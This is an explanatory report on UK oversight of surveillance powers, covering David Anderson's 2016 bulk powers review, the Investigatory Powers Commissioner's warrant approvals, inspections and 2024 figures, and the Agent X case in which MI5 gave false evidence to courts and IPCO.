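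MI6 had recruited agents for many years without personal datasets and did not claim that it needed them to do so. Its managers said that recruiting without them would be slower and more dangerous, for example because they might have to send an existing agent to confirm someone's identity. Anderson did not compare bulk powers with quite different uses of the money, such as hiring more armed police, because he considered that a political choice and had no evidence on the costs.

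| Power | Users in 2016 | Case studies supplied | Verdict on the operational case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk interception | GCHQ | 13 | Proven |
| Bulk acquisition | MI5, GCHQ | 25 from MI5, and one from GCHQ that also involved interception | Proven |
| Bulk personal datasets | MI5, MI6, GCHQ | 34 summaries, of which the team examined only some in detail | Proven |
| Bulk equipment interference | None | Two real cases of narrower hacking, and four hypothetical ones | "Distinct (though not yet proven)" |

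Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports used data from bulk interception, compared with about 5% for bulk acquisition. GCHQ had never used bulk equipment interference, so there was no record to examine. In the two real cases, GCHQ had used more limited authority to hack devices and identify extremists in Syria. Anderson thought similar situations were likely to arise in which GCHQ knew too little beforehand to justify a targeted warrant. He had said the agencies would fail his test if they could not show that an existing power had ever succeeded. He could not apply that rule to a power nobody had used, so he accepted the case for it "in principle". He also warned that large-scale hacking could do lasting damage to networks and would need especially rigorous oversight.

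### What a reader can check

One published case began in 2013, when GCHQ searched communications data from bulk interception and found an unknown email account in contact with an extremist in Syria, whom it suspected of helping to plan attacks on the West. The account's user was trying to hide his intentions. GCHQ read his messages and learned that he was leaving Syria for Europe to continue preparing an attack. It told the authorities in the country he had gone to, and they "took steps to disrupt his activities".

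The government had published a shorter version of this case, and Liberty argued that GCHQ could have found the man by "contact chaining", which means starting with a known suspect and following his contacts. This suggestion was reasonable on the published facts. Anderson answered that the extremists were using several means of communication to conceal what they were doing, a detail the government had left out. Contact chaining follows people who use the same means of communication, so he concluded that it would not have led to the unknown address.

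An outside reader can see that the extra detail, if true, defeats the objection, but has to take that detail on trust. The reader also can't find out who the man was, which country he went to, how close he was to an attack or what happened to him. Anderson had seen some of the intelligence reports and thought it "very unlikely" that GCHQ would have identified the man without bulk interception. Small errors are easier to catch, such as the report giving the same cross-reference to *A Question of Trust* for this case and for a quite different plot from 2009.

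In another example, GCHQ's searches led to a man in Britain who had offered to use his access to an airport for an attack and was later convicted. Cases that ended in court leave more of a public record, so a reader could look for the trial, but would still depend on Anderson's account of the role bulk data played.

Anderson was tempted to put the missing detail in a secret annex for the Prime Minister and Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, but decided it would be of little use because Parliament and the public could not read it. He wrote that the security check produced only minor changes and that nobody pressed him to alter his opinions. The report came out on 19 August without redactions, according to the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation's *Bulk Powers Review* (2016). It was unusually open for a report on secret powers, but without an annex the committee did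 not receive a fuller written account to check his reasoning against.

### Objections to the review

The agencies chose the case studies and had a strong incentive to choose successes. Anderson acknowledged that he had seen only a small sample of their work. His best protection against this bias was the internal papers, which covered far more than the chosen cases. His conclusions also agreed with those of earlier cleared overseers, several of them retired judges. A random sample of operations would have been a stronger safeguard.

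He was also partly reviewing his own opinion, since he had endorsed the usefulness of bulk interception a year earlier. He said at the outset that he was "not too proud to change [his] mind", but he again concluded that bulk interception was useful.

William Binney, a former technical director at America's National Security Agency, had told Parliament that bulk collection gives analysts too much useless data to work through and had cost lives. Two former GCHQ officials disagreed. The team put Binney's criticism to GCHQ, which showed them how it filtered out most of what it collected. Anderson sided with the former officials, but he agreed with Binney that the agency should cut the volume of data as early as possible. Having cleared reviewers helped here because Parliament could not have examined the filters itself, although the demonstration came from GCHQ, which had an interest in the answer.

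A power can also be useful and still be wrong to grant. Anderson agreed, writing that if Parliament automatically legalised every intrusive power that worked, "that way lies a police state". He avoided calling the powers "necessary", in case readers took the word as a judgment on proportionality, although Hayes had promised Starmer that the review would address whether the powers were necessary. Liberty wanted a much stricter test, under which surveillance had to be "strictly necessary for the obtaining of vital intelligence in an individual operation". Someone who applied that test could accept all of Anderson's factual findings and still oppose the powers.

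The public reaction left out much of this. Watts's *UK terror-law watchdog has given a green light to powers* (2016), in the Independent, reported that the watchdog had given the powers the go-ahead. In a UK Government press release (2016), Prime Minister Theresa May said the report demonstrated the "crucial importance" of the bulk powers in the Bill. She did not mention that one of them had never been used by the agencies. But critics of surveillance also valued the report as a source of information. Big Brother Watch's *David Anderson publishes his Report of the Bulk Powers Review* (2016) called it the most detailed examination of the powers.

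### The advisory panel, Strasbourg and the 2023 review

Anderson's only recommendation was to create a Technology Advisory Panel, which would advise the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and ministers on how technology was changing the powers and how the agencies could use them with less intrusion. He proposed it because he expected his findings to become outdated quickly. Encryption was already making bulk interception less useful outside cyber-defence, and a working request filter might one day weaken the case for bulk acquisition. The panel's members would be academics and industry experts with very high clearance. They could have worked for the agencies before, but could not be current employees or contractors. They would report every year and would not consider individual warrants.

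The idea had a precedent in two secret councils of outside scientists that already advised the agencies. Anderson learned of them and persuaded the government to disclose that they existed. By 2023 the Commissioner had a Technology Advisory Panel, and one of its members, John Davies, joined the team for Anderson's next review.

The European Court of Human Rights also used Anderson's earlier study in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, a challenge to the surveillance laws that the 2016 Act replaced. It cited his view that few laws were "more impenetrable" than the main one, and set out his explanation of why communications data is useful, for example in linking a suspect to an online account or showing that someone is innocent. The judges could not read the secret files behind these findings. Anderson had argued in 2016 that international courts in this position should treat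 reports by cleared overseers as a primary point of reference. The Court found that the old rules on bulk interception violated the right to privacy, so it was not deferring to the government when it used his work. But it credited the reviewer with "complete independence from government", which is generous because the Home Office controls the reviewer's pay and reappointment.

Anderson (2023), in *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, assessed changes the Home Office wanted to make to the Act. He had three months to report. The main proposal was to loosen the rules on bulk datasets in which people had little or no expectation of privacy. He supported it on condition that a judicial commissioner approved each dataset, or class of datasets, that the intelligence agencies wanted to treat this way. The Home Office also wanted to make it easier to find new suspects by searching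 records of the online services that people's devices connect to. Anderson accepted the aim but thought only the intelligence agencies should have this power, and only for national security and serious crime.

The Home Office had more influence over what he could discuss than it had in 2016. He held a public consultation but could not describe the proposals in as much detail as he wished, and he received few responses. He made no formal recommendation on some topics because the Home Office had not yet settled its policy and asked him not to. He warned that his consultation was no substitute for public and parliamentary scrutiny of a future bill. He also expected changing threats and technology, including AI, to require an entirely new Act for the 2030s.

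## The Investigatory Powers Commissioner

Anderson's 2016 review was a one-off, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner runs a permanent office that examines the bulk powers, and many others, every year. The office approves warrants and inspects their use. Unlike the Independent Reviewer, it has a legal right to information.

### A permanent office with legal powers

Sir Adrian Fulford became the first Commissioner in 2017, and Leveson succeeded him in 2019. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes an organisation with 13 judicial commissioners, a team of inspectors, and staff who decide on requests for communications data. IPCO spent £15.3 million in 2024/25, about £11 million of it on pay.

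Members of the Technology Advisory Panel, which Anderson had proposed, joined inspections in 2024 at MI5, MI6, GCHQ and three law enforcement bodies. They also helped the office define which uses of AI it should oversee. These include tools that help officials apply for warrants, analyse the data they obtain or manage its deletion.

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* protects the Commissioner better than the Terrorism Act 2006 protects the Independent Reviewer. Under section 227, the Prime Minister appoints the Commissioner, who must hold or have held high judicial office. The Lord Chancellor and the most senior judges of England and Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland must also jointly recommend the candidate. Section 228 sets a renewable three-year term. During that term, the Prime Minister needs the agreement of both Houses of Parliament to dismiss the Commissioner, except on a few grounds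 such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence. A government could still decline to reappoint a commissioner it found troublesome.

Parliament amended these rules in 2024. The Commissioner can now appoint up to two deputies, who can take even his most important decisions when he is unavailable. Under section 228A he can also appoint temporary judicial commissioners if he and the Secretary of State agree that exceptional circumstances have caused a shortage. He can appoint them without the senior judges' recommendation, for up to six months at a time and three years in total.

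Section 235 requires the bodies under review to give commissioners whatever documents and information they need for their work. In November 2023 IPCO's inspectors at the Foreign Office found that applications for certain overseas operations referred to documents they had not seen, which the department refused to show them. On 3 July 2024 the Foreign Secretary, Lord Cameron, upheld the refusal, arguing that the documents were outside the Commissioner's remit. No public body had refused the Commissioner a document before. Leveson asked the next Foreign Secretary, David Lammy, to reconsider and used his formal powers to back the request. The department handed over the documents in September. The legal right worked, but it took ten months, and the inspectors knew what to ask for only because the applications mentioned the documents.

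The office has less control over its money. Under section 238 a minister, in practice the Home Secretary, provides the staff and facilities that the minister considers necessary after consulting the Commissioner. IPCO inspects the Home Secretary's own department. Its allocation for 2025/26 was about 4% lower than the year before. In October 2024 Leveson cut the number of judicial commissioners from 15 to 13 and the days each one works from 90 to 80 a year, which reduced their total working days by 23%. IPCO said this would not affect authorisations but warned that further cuts could lead to fewer or shallower inspections.

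### One warrant through the double lock

Suppose MI5 wants to listen to the calls and read the messages of a man it suspects of planning an attack. An officer writes an application explaining why this is necessary for national security and why the intrusion is proportionate. The application should also cover the risk of picking up other people's conversations, and whether the man is likely to be in touch with a lawyer or journalist. The Home Secretary then decides whether to issue a warrant.

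The case then goes to a judicial commissioner, who reviews the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and the interception proportionate (section 23, *Part 2 Lawful interception of communications*). The commissioner can discuss the case with IPCO's lawyers, inspectors and technical panel, or ask for more information. If the commissioner approves, MI5 can begin the interception. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister can then ask Leveson to decide instead. The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* sets out the same procedure for warrants to hack devices.

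In an emergency, the Home Secretary can issue the warrant first and seek approval afterwards. Of the 3,058 targeted interception warrants in 2024, 264 were urgent, as were 565 of the 3,028 warrants to hack particular devices. If the commissioner refuses approval, the activity must stop, and the commissioner can order the agency to destroy what it collected. But what MI5 did before the refusal remains lawful under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*.

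For bulk warrants, the commissioner also reviews the "operational purposes", a list of the reasons for which analysts may examine the data. IPCO was satisfied that the purposes on the 2024 warrants met the legal test. However, the agencies cited the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants, and nobody had ever applied to modify one. A list that is nearly the same for every warrant does little to limit any of them. IPCO has asked the government whether the purposes could be more specific, at least for bulk interception, though it acknowledged that the agencies may need broad purposes to react quickly to a crisis.

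### How closely the judges look

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires commissioners to apply the principles of judicial review. In judicial review, a court decides whether a public body acted lawfully and usually avoids replacing the body's decision with its own. While Parliament was debating the bill, critics including Liberty argued that commissioners would therefore only check that the minister had followed the right procedure and reached a decision that was not absurd. Supporters replied that judicial review is stricter when a decision interferes with fundamental rights, because the court must then assess proportionality itself.

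The final wording leans towards the stricter reading. Commissioners must consider necessity and proportionality carefully enough to comply with the Act's general duties on privacy, which include asking whether a less intrusive method would do. In March 2018, IPCO's *Advisory Notice 1/2018* (2018) explained that the commissioners would not just ask whether the minister's decision was reasonable, since that would not be an independent safeguard. This is a strong commitment, but it is the commissioners' own interpretation and their successors could revise it.

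Even a strict commissioner has to rely on the agency for the facts. The suspect doesn't know about the application and has no representative at this stage, such as a special advocate, who could argue that the intelligence is weak. The commissioner can decide that the intrusion is too great for the threat described, but has few ways to check whether the description is right.

### From files to recommendations

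In 2024 IPCO inspected every police undercover unit in the country. At each unit an inspector interviewed staff, completed a questionnaire and checked the authorisations, risk assessments and management supervision for a selection of operations. IPCO combined the findings in a single report and sent it to the chief constable who leads on undercover policing. He endorsed all 17 recommendations.

The annual report records good compliance by the units and mentions "several key observations", but does not explain what these or the 17 recommendations were. Much more detail is public about an inspection of 11 Scottish prisons that year. Inspectors interviewed the staff who monitor prisoners' calls and mail, and reviewed their records. They found that many staff had no clear guidance, so the prison service could not demonstrate that its monitoring was necessary and proportionate. Leveson gave the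 service 12 points for action, including reviewing how staff record their reasons for listening to a call and making sure they do not accidentally monitor exempt calls. IPCO planned to check progress during 2025.

IPCO cannot force the government to carry out its recommendations. It had complained for years about the ageing computer system that law enforcement bodies use to manage intercepted material. The Home Office planned to replace it in 2020, then in 2025/26, but said in July 2024 that it would no longer deliver a central replacement. Leveson called the lack of a coherent plan "unacceptable", and the old system stayed in use.

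Sometimes the government responds to a finding by changing the rule. In 2023, inspectors discovered that MI5 had arrangements with companies to receive communications data voluntarily. Under an official code, public authorities were not to invite phone and internet companies to share data by relying on exemptions in data protection law. MI5 and GCHQ argued that the companies needed no exemption, since customers could already learn from statutes that such sharing was possible. Leveson found it "wholly unrealistic" to expect customers to know complex legislation, and he ruled that both agencies had made an error. But he also saw merit in their argument that strict compliance would be unworkable, and the government deleted the rule from the code in June 2025. The inspection revealed a practice that the public had not known about, but its main result was to make the practice easier to continue.

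### The figures for 2024

Public bodies obtained 363,656 warrants and authorisations in 2024, of which 345,567 were for communications data. IPCO's staff decide most of those requests, and judges see very few of them. The table shows the decisions that went to a judicial commissioner for approval.

| Power | Considered | Approved | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,059 | 3,058 | 1 |
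| Targeted equipment interference (hacking) | 3,036 | 3,028 | 8 |
| Intrusive surveillance, such as bugging a home | 515 | 515 | 0 |
| Examining a particular person's data from bulk collection | 209 | 209 | 0 |
| Bulk personal datasets | 159 | 158 | 1 |
| Bulk equipment interference | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| Bulk interception | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Bulk acquisition of communications data | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| Keeping legally privileged material | 144 | 141 | 3 |
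| Identifying journalists' sources from communications data | 13 | 13 | 0 |

GCHQ had not yet used bulk equipment interference in 2016. Warrants and renewals for it rose from 10 in 2019 to 29 in 2024. These numbers do not show whether the hacking has been as useful as GCHQ predicted.

The overall totals are inexact. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* (2025) gave the number of authorisations for 2023 as "just under 360,000". Seven months later, IPCO corrected this to 337,615 after finding possible double-counting and inconsistent reporting by the public bodies that supply the data. The correction means that the use of these powers grew by about 8% in 2024, rather than barely growing.

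IPCO carried out 393 inspections in 2024, up from 386 in 2023. Of the 2024 inspections, 157 were of police and other law enforcement agencies, and 36 were of the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence.

The office found no serious errors in 2024 and two in 2023, one involving officials seizing migrants' phones and the other a wrongful arrest. But under section 231 an error is serious only if it caused someone significant prejudice or harm, and a breach of human rights is not enough by itself. In one 2024 case, police investigating child grooming relied on an incomplete internet address and questioned people at a home that had no connection with the suspect. Leveson decided that this had not caused significant harm. Under the Act, the Commissioner can tell someone about an error only if it is serious and telling them is in the public interest.

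Lesser errors are much more common, and a rise can be a good sign. The three intelligence agencies reported 333 in 2024, up from 222. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets rose from 43 to 113, which IPCO put down to MI5 checking its staff's searches more thoroughly. Most were typing mistakes. The National Crime Agency's errors in handling intercepted material were more worrying. They rose from 18 to 47, partly because of poor training and staff not following guidance, and the rate had not fallen by the end of the year.

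### What the low refusal rate means

Judicial commissioners refused 13 of about 7,200 applications in 2024. IPCO attributed similarly low figures for 2023 to careful preparation by public bodies and a rigorous approach by the commissioners.

The first half of this explanation is plausible. Lawyers, officials and usually a minister consider an application to intercept or hack before a judge receives it, and agencies soon learn what the judges will reject. The number of formal refusals also leaves out some of the scrutiny. In 2024 the commissioners asked for more information in 93 cases, and in most of these the applicant answered the question or changed the application and then got approval.

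The number of rejections alone understates how often IPCO's staff challenge applications for communications data. In 2024 they rejected only 65 applications but sent back 29,129 for more work, about 9% of those they decided. The most common reason was that the applicant had not shown why the data was necessary.

A low refusal rate is still no evidence of rigour, because lenient judges would also refuse few applications. The number of approved warrants that inspectors later found to rest on wrong or incomplete information would be more useful evidence, but IPCO doesn't publish it. A 2024 case gives some reason for caution. The prison service in England and Wales obtained an authorisation for intrusive surveillance with an application that did not identify the equipment or its location. IPCO later found that the application had too little detail to show that the surveillance was necessary and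 proportionate. The minister had reportedly been briefed orally, but the rules require this information in writing.

### MI5's unlawful data storage

Judges can also approve a well-prepared application because the agency has misled them. Agencies may collect private material under a warrant only if they have proper arrangements to limit who sees and copies it, and to delete it when they no longer need it. The Home Secretary must be satisfied that these arrangements exist before issuing a warrant. The judicial commissioners, who began approving warrants in 2018, relied on MI5's assurances about the arrangements.

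MI5 was keeping some of this material on systems where it could not be sure that its staff followed those rules. It risked holding data it should have deleted, including confidential communications between lawyers and their clients. People inside MI5 had known about serious problems for years, but MI5 did not tell the Commissioner's office until February 2019.

Fulford, then Commissioner, sent in inspectors in March. On 5 April he concluded that MI5 had held the data unlawfully, and that what it had told the judges was inconsistent with what it had known. He said MI5 was in effect in "special measures", meaning that his office would need more persuading than usual to accept its assurances. But he accepted that, with new safeguards in place, judges could keep approving MI5's warrants.

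The public first learned of the problem in May 2019, when the Home Secretary, Sajid Javid, told Parliament in a short written statement that MI5 had identified "compliance risks" in the way it stored data. Much more came out in June, when the government had to disclose Fulford's decision and other documents in Liberty's existing High Court challenge to the 2016 Act.

Liberty and another campaign group, Privacy International, then took the matter to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the agencies. In January 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully between late 2014 and April 2019. It also found that the Home Secretary had acted unlawfully from late 2016 by approving warrants without making adequate enquiries about MI5's safeguards. But it did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to delete the data.

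For several months, judges approved MI5's warrants on the basis of false assurances. The refusal figures could not have revealed this, and inspections had not found the problem. Once MI5 admitted it, the Commissioner's powers were effective, and his inspectors established within weeks that the problem was serious. But the office depended on MI5 to report the problem, and MI5 had delayed doing so for a long time.

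People inside these bodies can now follow a published procedure to take serious concerns directly to IPCO. In 2024 the office received three such reports. It found one unsubstantiated, closed another for lack of information and was still investigating the third when it wrote its annual report.

Data handling has remained a weakness. In 2023 IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to check their records of laptops, tablets and USB sticks. Both agencies were unable to find a considerable number of devices. Some of these might have held material classified as high as top secret, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO blamed a previous lack of proper audits, and both agencies have since introduced better tracking.

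### Gaps the Commissioner has reported

The Commissioner has no legal role in overseeing how GCHQ receives and keeps confidential material from foreign partners, such as a lawyer's advice to a client. If GCHQ had collected the same material under its own warrant, it would have had to notify a judicial commissioner or ask for approval. GCHQ voluntarily refers the partners' material to a judicial commissioner. Leveson asked the government to make this a legal requirement, but the 2024 amendments did not do so.

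The double lock does not cover some operations. In 2024 ministers issued 92 warrants for acts overseas by MI6 and GCHQ, and 436 for the agencies to interfere with property or radio communications, none of which needed a judge's approval. IPCO inspects these warrants afterwards, which is how it came across the documents that the Foreign Office refused to hand over.

The 2024 amendments created warrants for agencies to search bulk datasets that other organisations hold, and these searches may be difficult to inspect even afterwards. The agencies may know little about a dataset when they apply. They also do not want the organisation to have a record of whom they looked up, and without that record it may be impossible to audit their searches. IPCO understood the agencies' reasons but said this posed an "inherent difficulty" for oversight.

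An intelligence agency that suffers a serious breach of personal data normally has to tell the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law. It doesn't have to if the breach also counts as an error under the 2016 Act. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner can't enforce data protection law himself, and the Information Commissioner might never hear of the breach unless IPCO passes it on. IPCO considers itself badly placed to do so because the information may be too sensitive.

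### Publication and delay

Under section 234, the Commissioner sends his annual report to the Prime Minister, who must publish it and lay it before Parliament. The Prime Minister may leave out any part that he thinks would harm national security, the fight against serious crime, the country's economic well-being or the work of the bodies under review. He must consult the Commissioner first but doesn't need his agreement, and he must tell Parliament whether he has left anything out.

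The Prime Minister has more control over special reports, which the Commissioner can write at any time. The Act does not require the Prime Minister to publish them, and the Commissioner may publish one only if the Prime Minister asks.

Leveson submitted his report covering 2024 on 24 July 2025. Keir Starmer, by then Prime Minister, laid it before Parliament almost five months later. In an accompanying statement, Starmer (2025) said the report contained nothing too sensitive to publish. In earlier years Leveson had written separately to the Prime Minister about details that could not be made public, but he said there had been no need this time.

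The Act requires the Commissioner to report as soon as reasonably practicable after the end of the year and gives the Prime Minister no deadline for publication. IPCO's *Annual Reports* lists the dates on which recent reports appeared:

| Year covered | Published | Time after the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 20 March 2023 | over 14 months |
| 2022 | 26 March 2024 | almost 15 months |
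| 2023 | 22 May 2025 | almost 17 months |
| 2024 | 16 December 2025 | over 11 months |

Leveson shortened and reorganised the report on 2024 partly to publish it sooner, and it came out faster than the others. Even so, Parliament had to wait until the end of 2025 to read about the Foreign Office's refusal of July 2024, more than a year after the dispute ended. Leveson had promised to say more about Agent X in the report for 2025, but the list still did not include that report on 7 August 2026.

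## How MI5 misled the Commissioner in the Agent X case

### What MI5 told the BBC and the court

In June 2020 MI5's head of communications, whom the courts call Officer 2, telephoned Daniel De Simone, a BBC journalist who was investigating a neo-Nazi. Officer 2 tried to persuade De Simone to leave the man out of a forthcoming story by disclosing that he was an MI5 informant. They had nine calls, one lasting 45 minutes, and another MI5 officer joined one of them. Officer 2 also departed from the NCND policy for five other people De Simone was investigating. De Simone kept notes and recordings.

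The agent, known as X, abused two of his partners. He told one of them, known as Beth, that he worked for MI5 in order to terrify and control her. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Is MI5 Being Accused of Lying to the Courts?*, he attacked her with a machete, and later, while the police were investigating him, MI5 helped him leave Britain to continue his intelligence work.

By late 2021 the BBC was planning a programme that would name X. In January 2022 the Attorney General, Suella Braverman, asked the High Court for an injunction to stop it. A senior MI5 officer, Witness A, said in evidence that MI5 had neither confirmed nor denied X's status in its discussions with De Simone. De Simone replied in a statement that this account did not match his recollection "in various respects".

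The special advocates, who represented the BBC in the closed part of the case, asked for MI5's notes of the calls. The government answered that there were none. It argued that MI5 must have kept to NCND, because staff would have recorded any departure from it and the BBC had not alleged one. Three senior judges later rejected this reasoning in *HM Attorney General for England and Wales v BBC* (Carr, Sharp and Chamberlain, 2025). They pointed out that the lack of notes should have made MI5 less sure of what its officer had said. De Simone had made no further comment because the exchange was closed and he did not know about it.

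The special advocates then sent 11 precise questions, including one about how Witness A knew what had happened in the calls. The answers came on 24 February, after the judge had agreed to closed hearings and five days before the main hearing. At least two of the answers were apparently false. In one, the government told the advocates that MI5 had no policy of noting all its calls with journalists, but MI5's written policy required staff to record every contact with the media.

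In April the judge allowed the BBC to broadcast its story without identifying X, and the BBC has not asked for permission to name him since. The false evidence helped persuade the judge to hear part of the case in closed session, though it did not determine the April ruling. The closed session excluded the BBC's lawyers from an argument about something MI5 had itself told the BBC.

In May 2022 Beth brought a claim against MI5 in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, arguing partly that X had used his status as an agent to abuse her. In June 2024 the tribunal allowed MI5 to refuse to say whether X was an agent. MI5 misled two judges in that hearing, including Rupert Jones, apparently the same Rupert Jones who became Independent Reviewer in 2026. When Beth challenged the ruling in the High Court, MI5 relied on the false evidence a third time.

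### How a correct draft became a false report

IPCO began to examine MI5's handling of X in 2022, after the BBC's programme. That August its inspectors found a document authorising Officer 2 to reveal X's status if he thought it necessary. They concluded that he had done so, and IPCO sent MI5 a draft report containing that finding. The High Court and the text of the BBC's article both date the draft to February 2023. A caption in the article dates an extract to November 2023, but that extract may come from a later version.

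MI5 denied the finding and told IPCO that nobody had ever disclosed X's status to the BBC. In December 2023 Leveson replied that IPCO was entitled to infer from the records, on the balance of probabilities, that MI5 had disclosed it. He noted that MI5 had produced no document to support its denial and had failed to explain how else it had persuaded De Simone to drop the story. He wrote that MI5 had either kept poor records or not shown its records to his inspectors, and that both would be serious failures.

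Leveson was right, and his reasoning was better than MI5's, but MI5 repeated its denial and IPCO gave way. IPCO's final report of March 2024 made three false claims: that MI5 had planned not to reveal X's status, that it had no policy of recording all such exchanges with journalists, and that De Simone's court statement confirmed that no disclosure had taken place.

IPCO later told the BBC that it had based the first two on MI5's assurances, but accepted that the third was its own interpretation of De Simone's statement. This is the most awkward part of the affair for IPCO, because the statement disputed MI5's account and IPCO cited it as confirmation.

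IPCO withdrew some of its criticism but kept what it had said about MI5's record-keeping. Its inspectors had also found significant failings in how MI5 managed X, which MI5 had to correct immediately. The public learned very little of this at the time. IPCO later confirmed that the "historical" MI5 informant case mentioned in its annual reports for 2022 and 2023 was X's.

### The recording

De Simone wrote to MI5 in November 2024 to say that the BBC planned to report what Officer 2 had told him. A week later government lawyers replied that MI5 stood by all of Witness A's account, and invited him to produce his evidence. On 13 December MI5's lawyers went to the BBC's headquarters and listened to a recording of one of the calls. Five days later the government told the High Court that part of its evidence might be wrong. In January 2025 MI5 and the Attorney General admitted that it was false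 and apologised.

MI5 maintained the false account for almost three years. The special advocates and IPCO both suspected the truth during that time, but MI5 corrected its evidence only after hearing proof it could not dispute.

### Why the High Court rejected two inquiries

MI5 then investigated its staff internally, and the government's former chief lawyer, Sir Jonathan Jones, conducted an external review. By April 2025 both inquiries had concluded that nobody at MI5 had set out to mislead the court. Jones blamed Officer 2's faulty memory and the absence of notes. He could not see why Officer 2 would have lied, since MI5 had authorised him to reveal X's status and De Simone was likely to have kept a record that would expose a lie.

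This was a reasonable argument on the facts Jones had, but neither inquiry had asked De Simone for his account. De Simone then gave the court details of the other calls. He also produced text messages from October 2021 that he thought showed Officer 2 still remembered those calls clearly. The investigators considered this material and did not change their conclusions.

Carr and her fellow judges refused to rely on either inquiry, for three reasons:

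- The investigators had reached their conclusions without asking the only other person who knew what Officer 2 had said.
- Jones's terms of reference told him to establish what had happened but not why individuals had acted as they did. The judges could not see how he could do the first without the second. He had also ruled out deliberate deception before speaking to Officer 2 himself.
- People who have already decided that nobody lied will find it hard to reconsider fairly when new evidence arrives.

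They also objected to the open version of Jones's report. Jones and a senior MI5 official, Witness B, had both assured the court that it was a fair and accurate account of the closed one. The special advocates asked to see the closed report. The government resisted until the judge managing the case, Martin Chamberlain, indicated that he would probably order its disclosure. When Chamberlain read it, he learned that IPCO had investigated the same calls and that Leveson had at one point believed MI5 had revealed X's status. The open version had left this out, and MI5's witnesses had not mentioned it, even in closed evidence.

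On 2 July 2025 Carr and colleagues postponed any decision on contempt of court and recommended a new investigation under the Commissioner. The tribunal agreed on 30 July. It also found that MI5 had failed to disclose several relevant internal policies, according to *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal's judgment on MI5's false evidence*, a statement by Beth's lawyers, the Centre for Women's Justice. IPCO (2025) announced the same day that the tribunal had sent it further questions about MI5's candour.

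### Sir John Goldring's investigation

The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, formally ordered the investigation in September 2025. Leveson said in IPCO's *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* that he had needed his statutory powers extended to carry it out. He had already chosen his deputy, Sir John Goldring, to lead it with a small team and security-cleared lawyers. The investigation's purpose, according to IPCO's *Agent X Investigation*, is to establish the facts, identify failures in MI5's systems and procedures, and make recommendations where appropriate.

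By December 2025 the team had reviewed many documents that neither the High Court nor the tribunal had received, according to a progress letter from IPCO. It had also obtained written answers to numerous requests, some of them long and detailed. Goldring took about ten months and reached a very different conclusion from the earlier inquiries. He found that MI5 had given three courts "false evidence, based on lies".

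Officer 2 knew throughout that he had revealed X's status, but told his colleagues a "wholly fictitious account". Goldring also found that Officer 2 never had proper authorisation for the disclosure, although the document IPCO's inspectors saw in 2022 and the High Court's 2025 account had both suggested that he did. This finding removes the main support for Jones's argument, because an officer who had revealed X's status without proper authority had an obvious reason to lie about it.

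Officer 2 had told his successor, Officer 3, only that he "thought he had not" confirmed X's status. Officer 3 turned this into an assurance that MI5 had kept to its policy. According to IBTimes UK, Goldring cited an email in which Officer 3 accepted that misleading the court in this way could amount to perjury. Goldring also found that Officer 3 had "effectively shut down" the team that handled X when its members tried to warn that MI5 had broken the policy. He criticised Witness A less severely, for overstating his knowledge at an internal meeting with lawyers.

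The findings on MI5 as an organisation are at least as serious. Some other staff knew the truth, and MI5 had shared it with MI6 and a foreign intelligence partner. X's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions. MI5's lawyers assumed that everyone who contributed to a witness statement understood the duty of candour, so they did not explain it. When MI5 reassured IPCO, it relied on the wrong answers it had already given the court and the special advocates. Goldring concluded that on the second occasion MI5 should certainly have checked further before replying.

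Goldring had a remit to make recommendations, but IPCO instead emphasised a "major change programme" that MI5's Director General, Sir Ken McCallum, had already begun. Leveson promised to monitor the programme and to report again if progress was too slow.

The way the report was released avoided one weakness of the Jones review. The High Court and the tribunal's president received the closed version on 6 July 2026, the same day as ministers and ten days before the open version came out. The judges could therefore compare the two without first having to make MI5 hand over the closed one.

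The choice of investigator is open to criticism. Goldring had worked at IPCO since 2017, and IPCO had adopted the false account in its own report. In its summary of his findings, IPCO explains how MI5 misled it but does not discuss whether it should have kept to its draft. Someone from outside could have judged that question more freely. But Goldring's team already had access to secret material, and he was not lenient with MI5. He also did not need to please Leveson to keep his job, because he had stayed on only to finish the investigation. IPCO's *Sir John Goldring Retires as Deputy Investigatory Powers Commissioner* (2026) announced his departure a week after publication.

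### The contempt ruling and the promised changes

Someone who causes a false statement to go before a court, without honestly believing it, may be in contempt and face up to two years in prison. When judges think a contempt may have occurred, they must consider whether to start proceedings themselves, but they can decide that proceedings would not be worthwhile.

At a hearing in September 2026, Beth's barrister, Charlotte Kilroy, argued for contempt proceedings against current or former officers and against McCallum as head of MI5. LBC's *Britain’s top spy chief should face contempt proceedings* reported her saying that the dishonesty was sustained, went well beyond one "bad apple" and had benefited MI5. JNS's *Britain’s MI5 security agency admits officers gave false evidence* reported that MI5 accepted Goldring's findings "without reservation". But MI5's barrister, Tim Otty, argued that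 contempt proceedings were neither necessary nor appropriate. Among other things, he told the judges that Officer 2 had lost his strong reputation among colleagues.

On 3 November the High Court declined to start proceedings against any individual officer, McCallum or MI5 itself, because doing so would not be "in the public interest". ABC Color's *La Justicia británica exime al MI5 de un proceso de desacato* (2026) attributes this to the great complexity of such a case. According to Cyprus Mail's *MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence, court rules* (2026), the judges said police could still pass the matter to prosecutors if they believed they had enough evidence of a crime such as perverting the course of justice.

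In *Spies and judges*, an opinion piece for Prospect magazine, Green describes the ruling as a decision that holding MI5 to account was not in the public interest. This is slightly overstated, since a criminal prosecution remains possible and Goldring's findings are public. But the ruling does weaken the deterrent, because the High Court chose not to use its own power to punish even though three courts had received false evidence and an official investigation had found that the evidence was based on lies.

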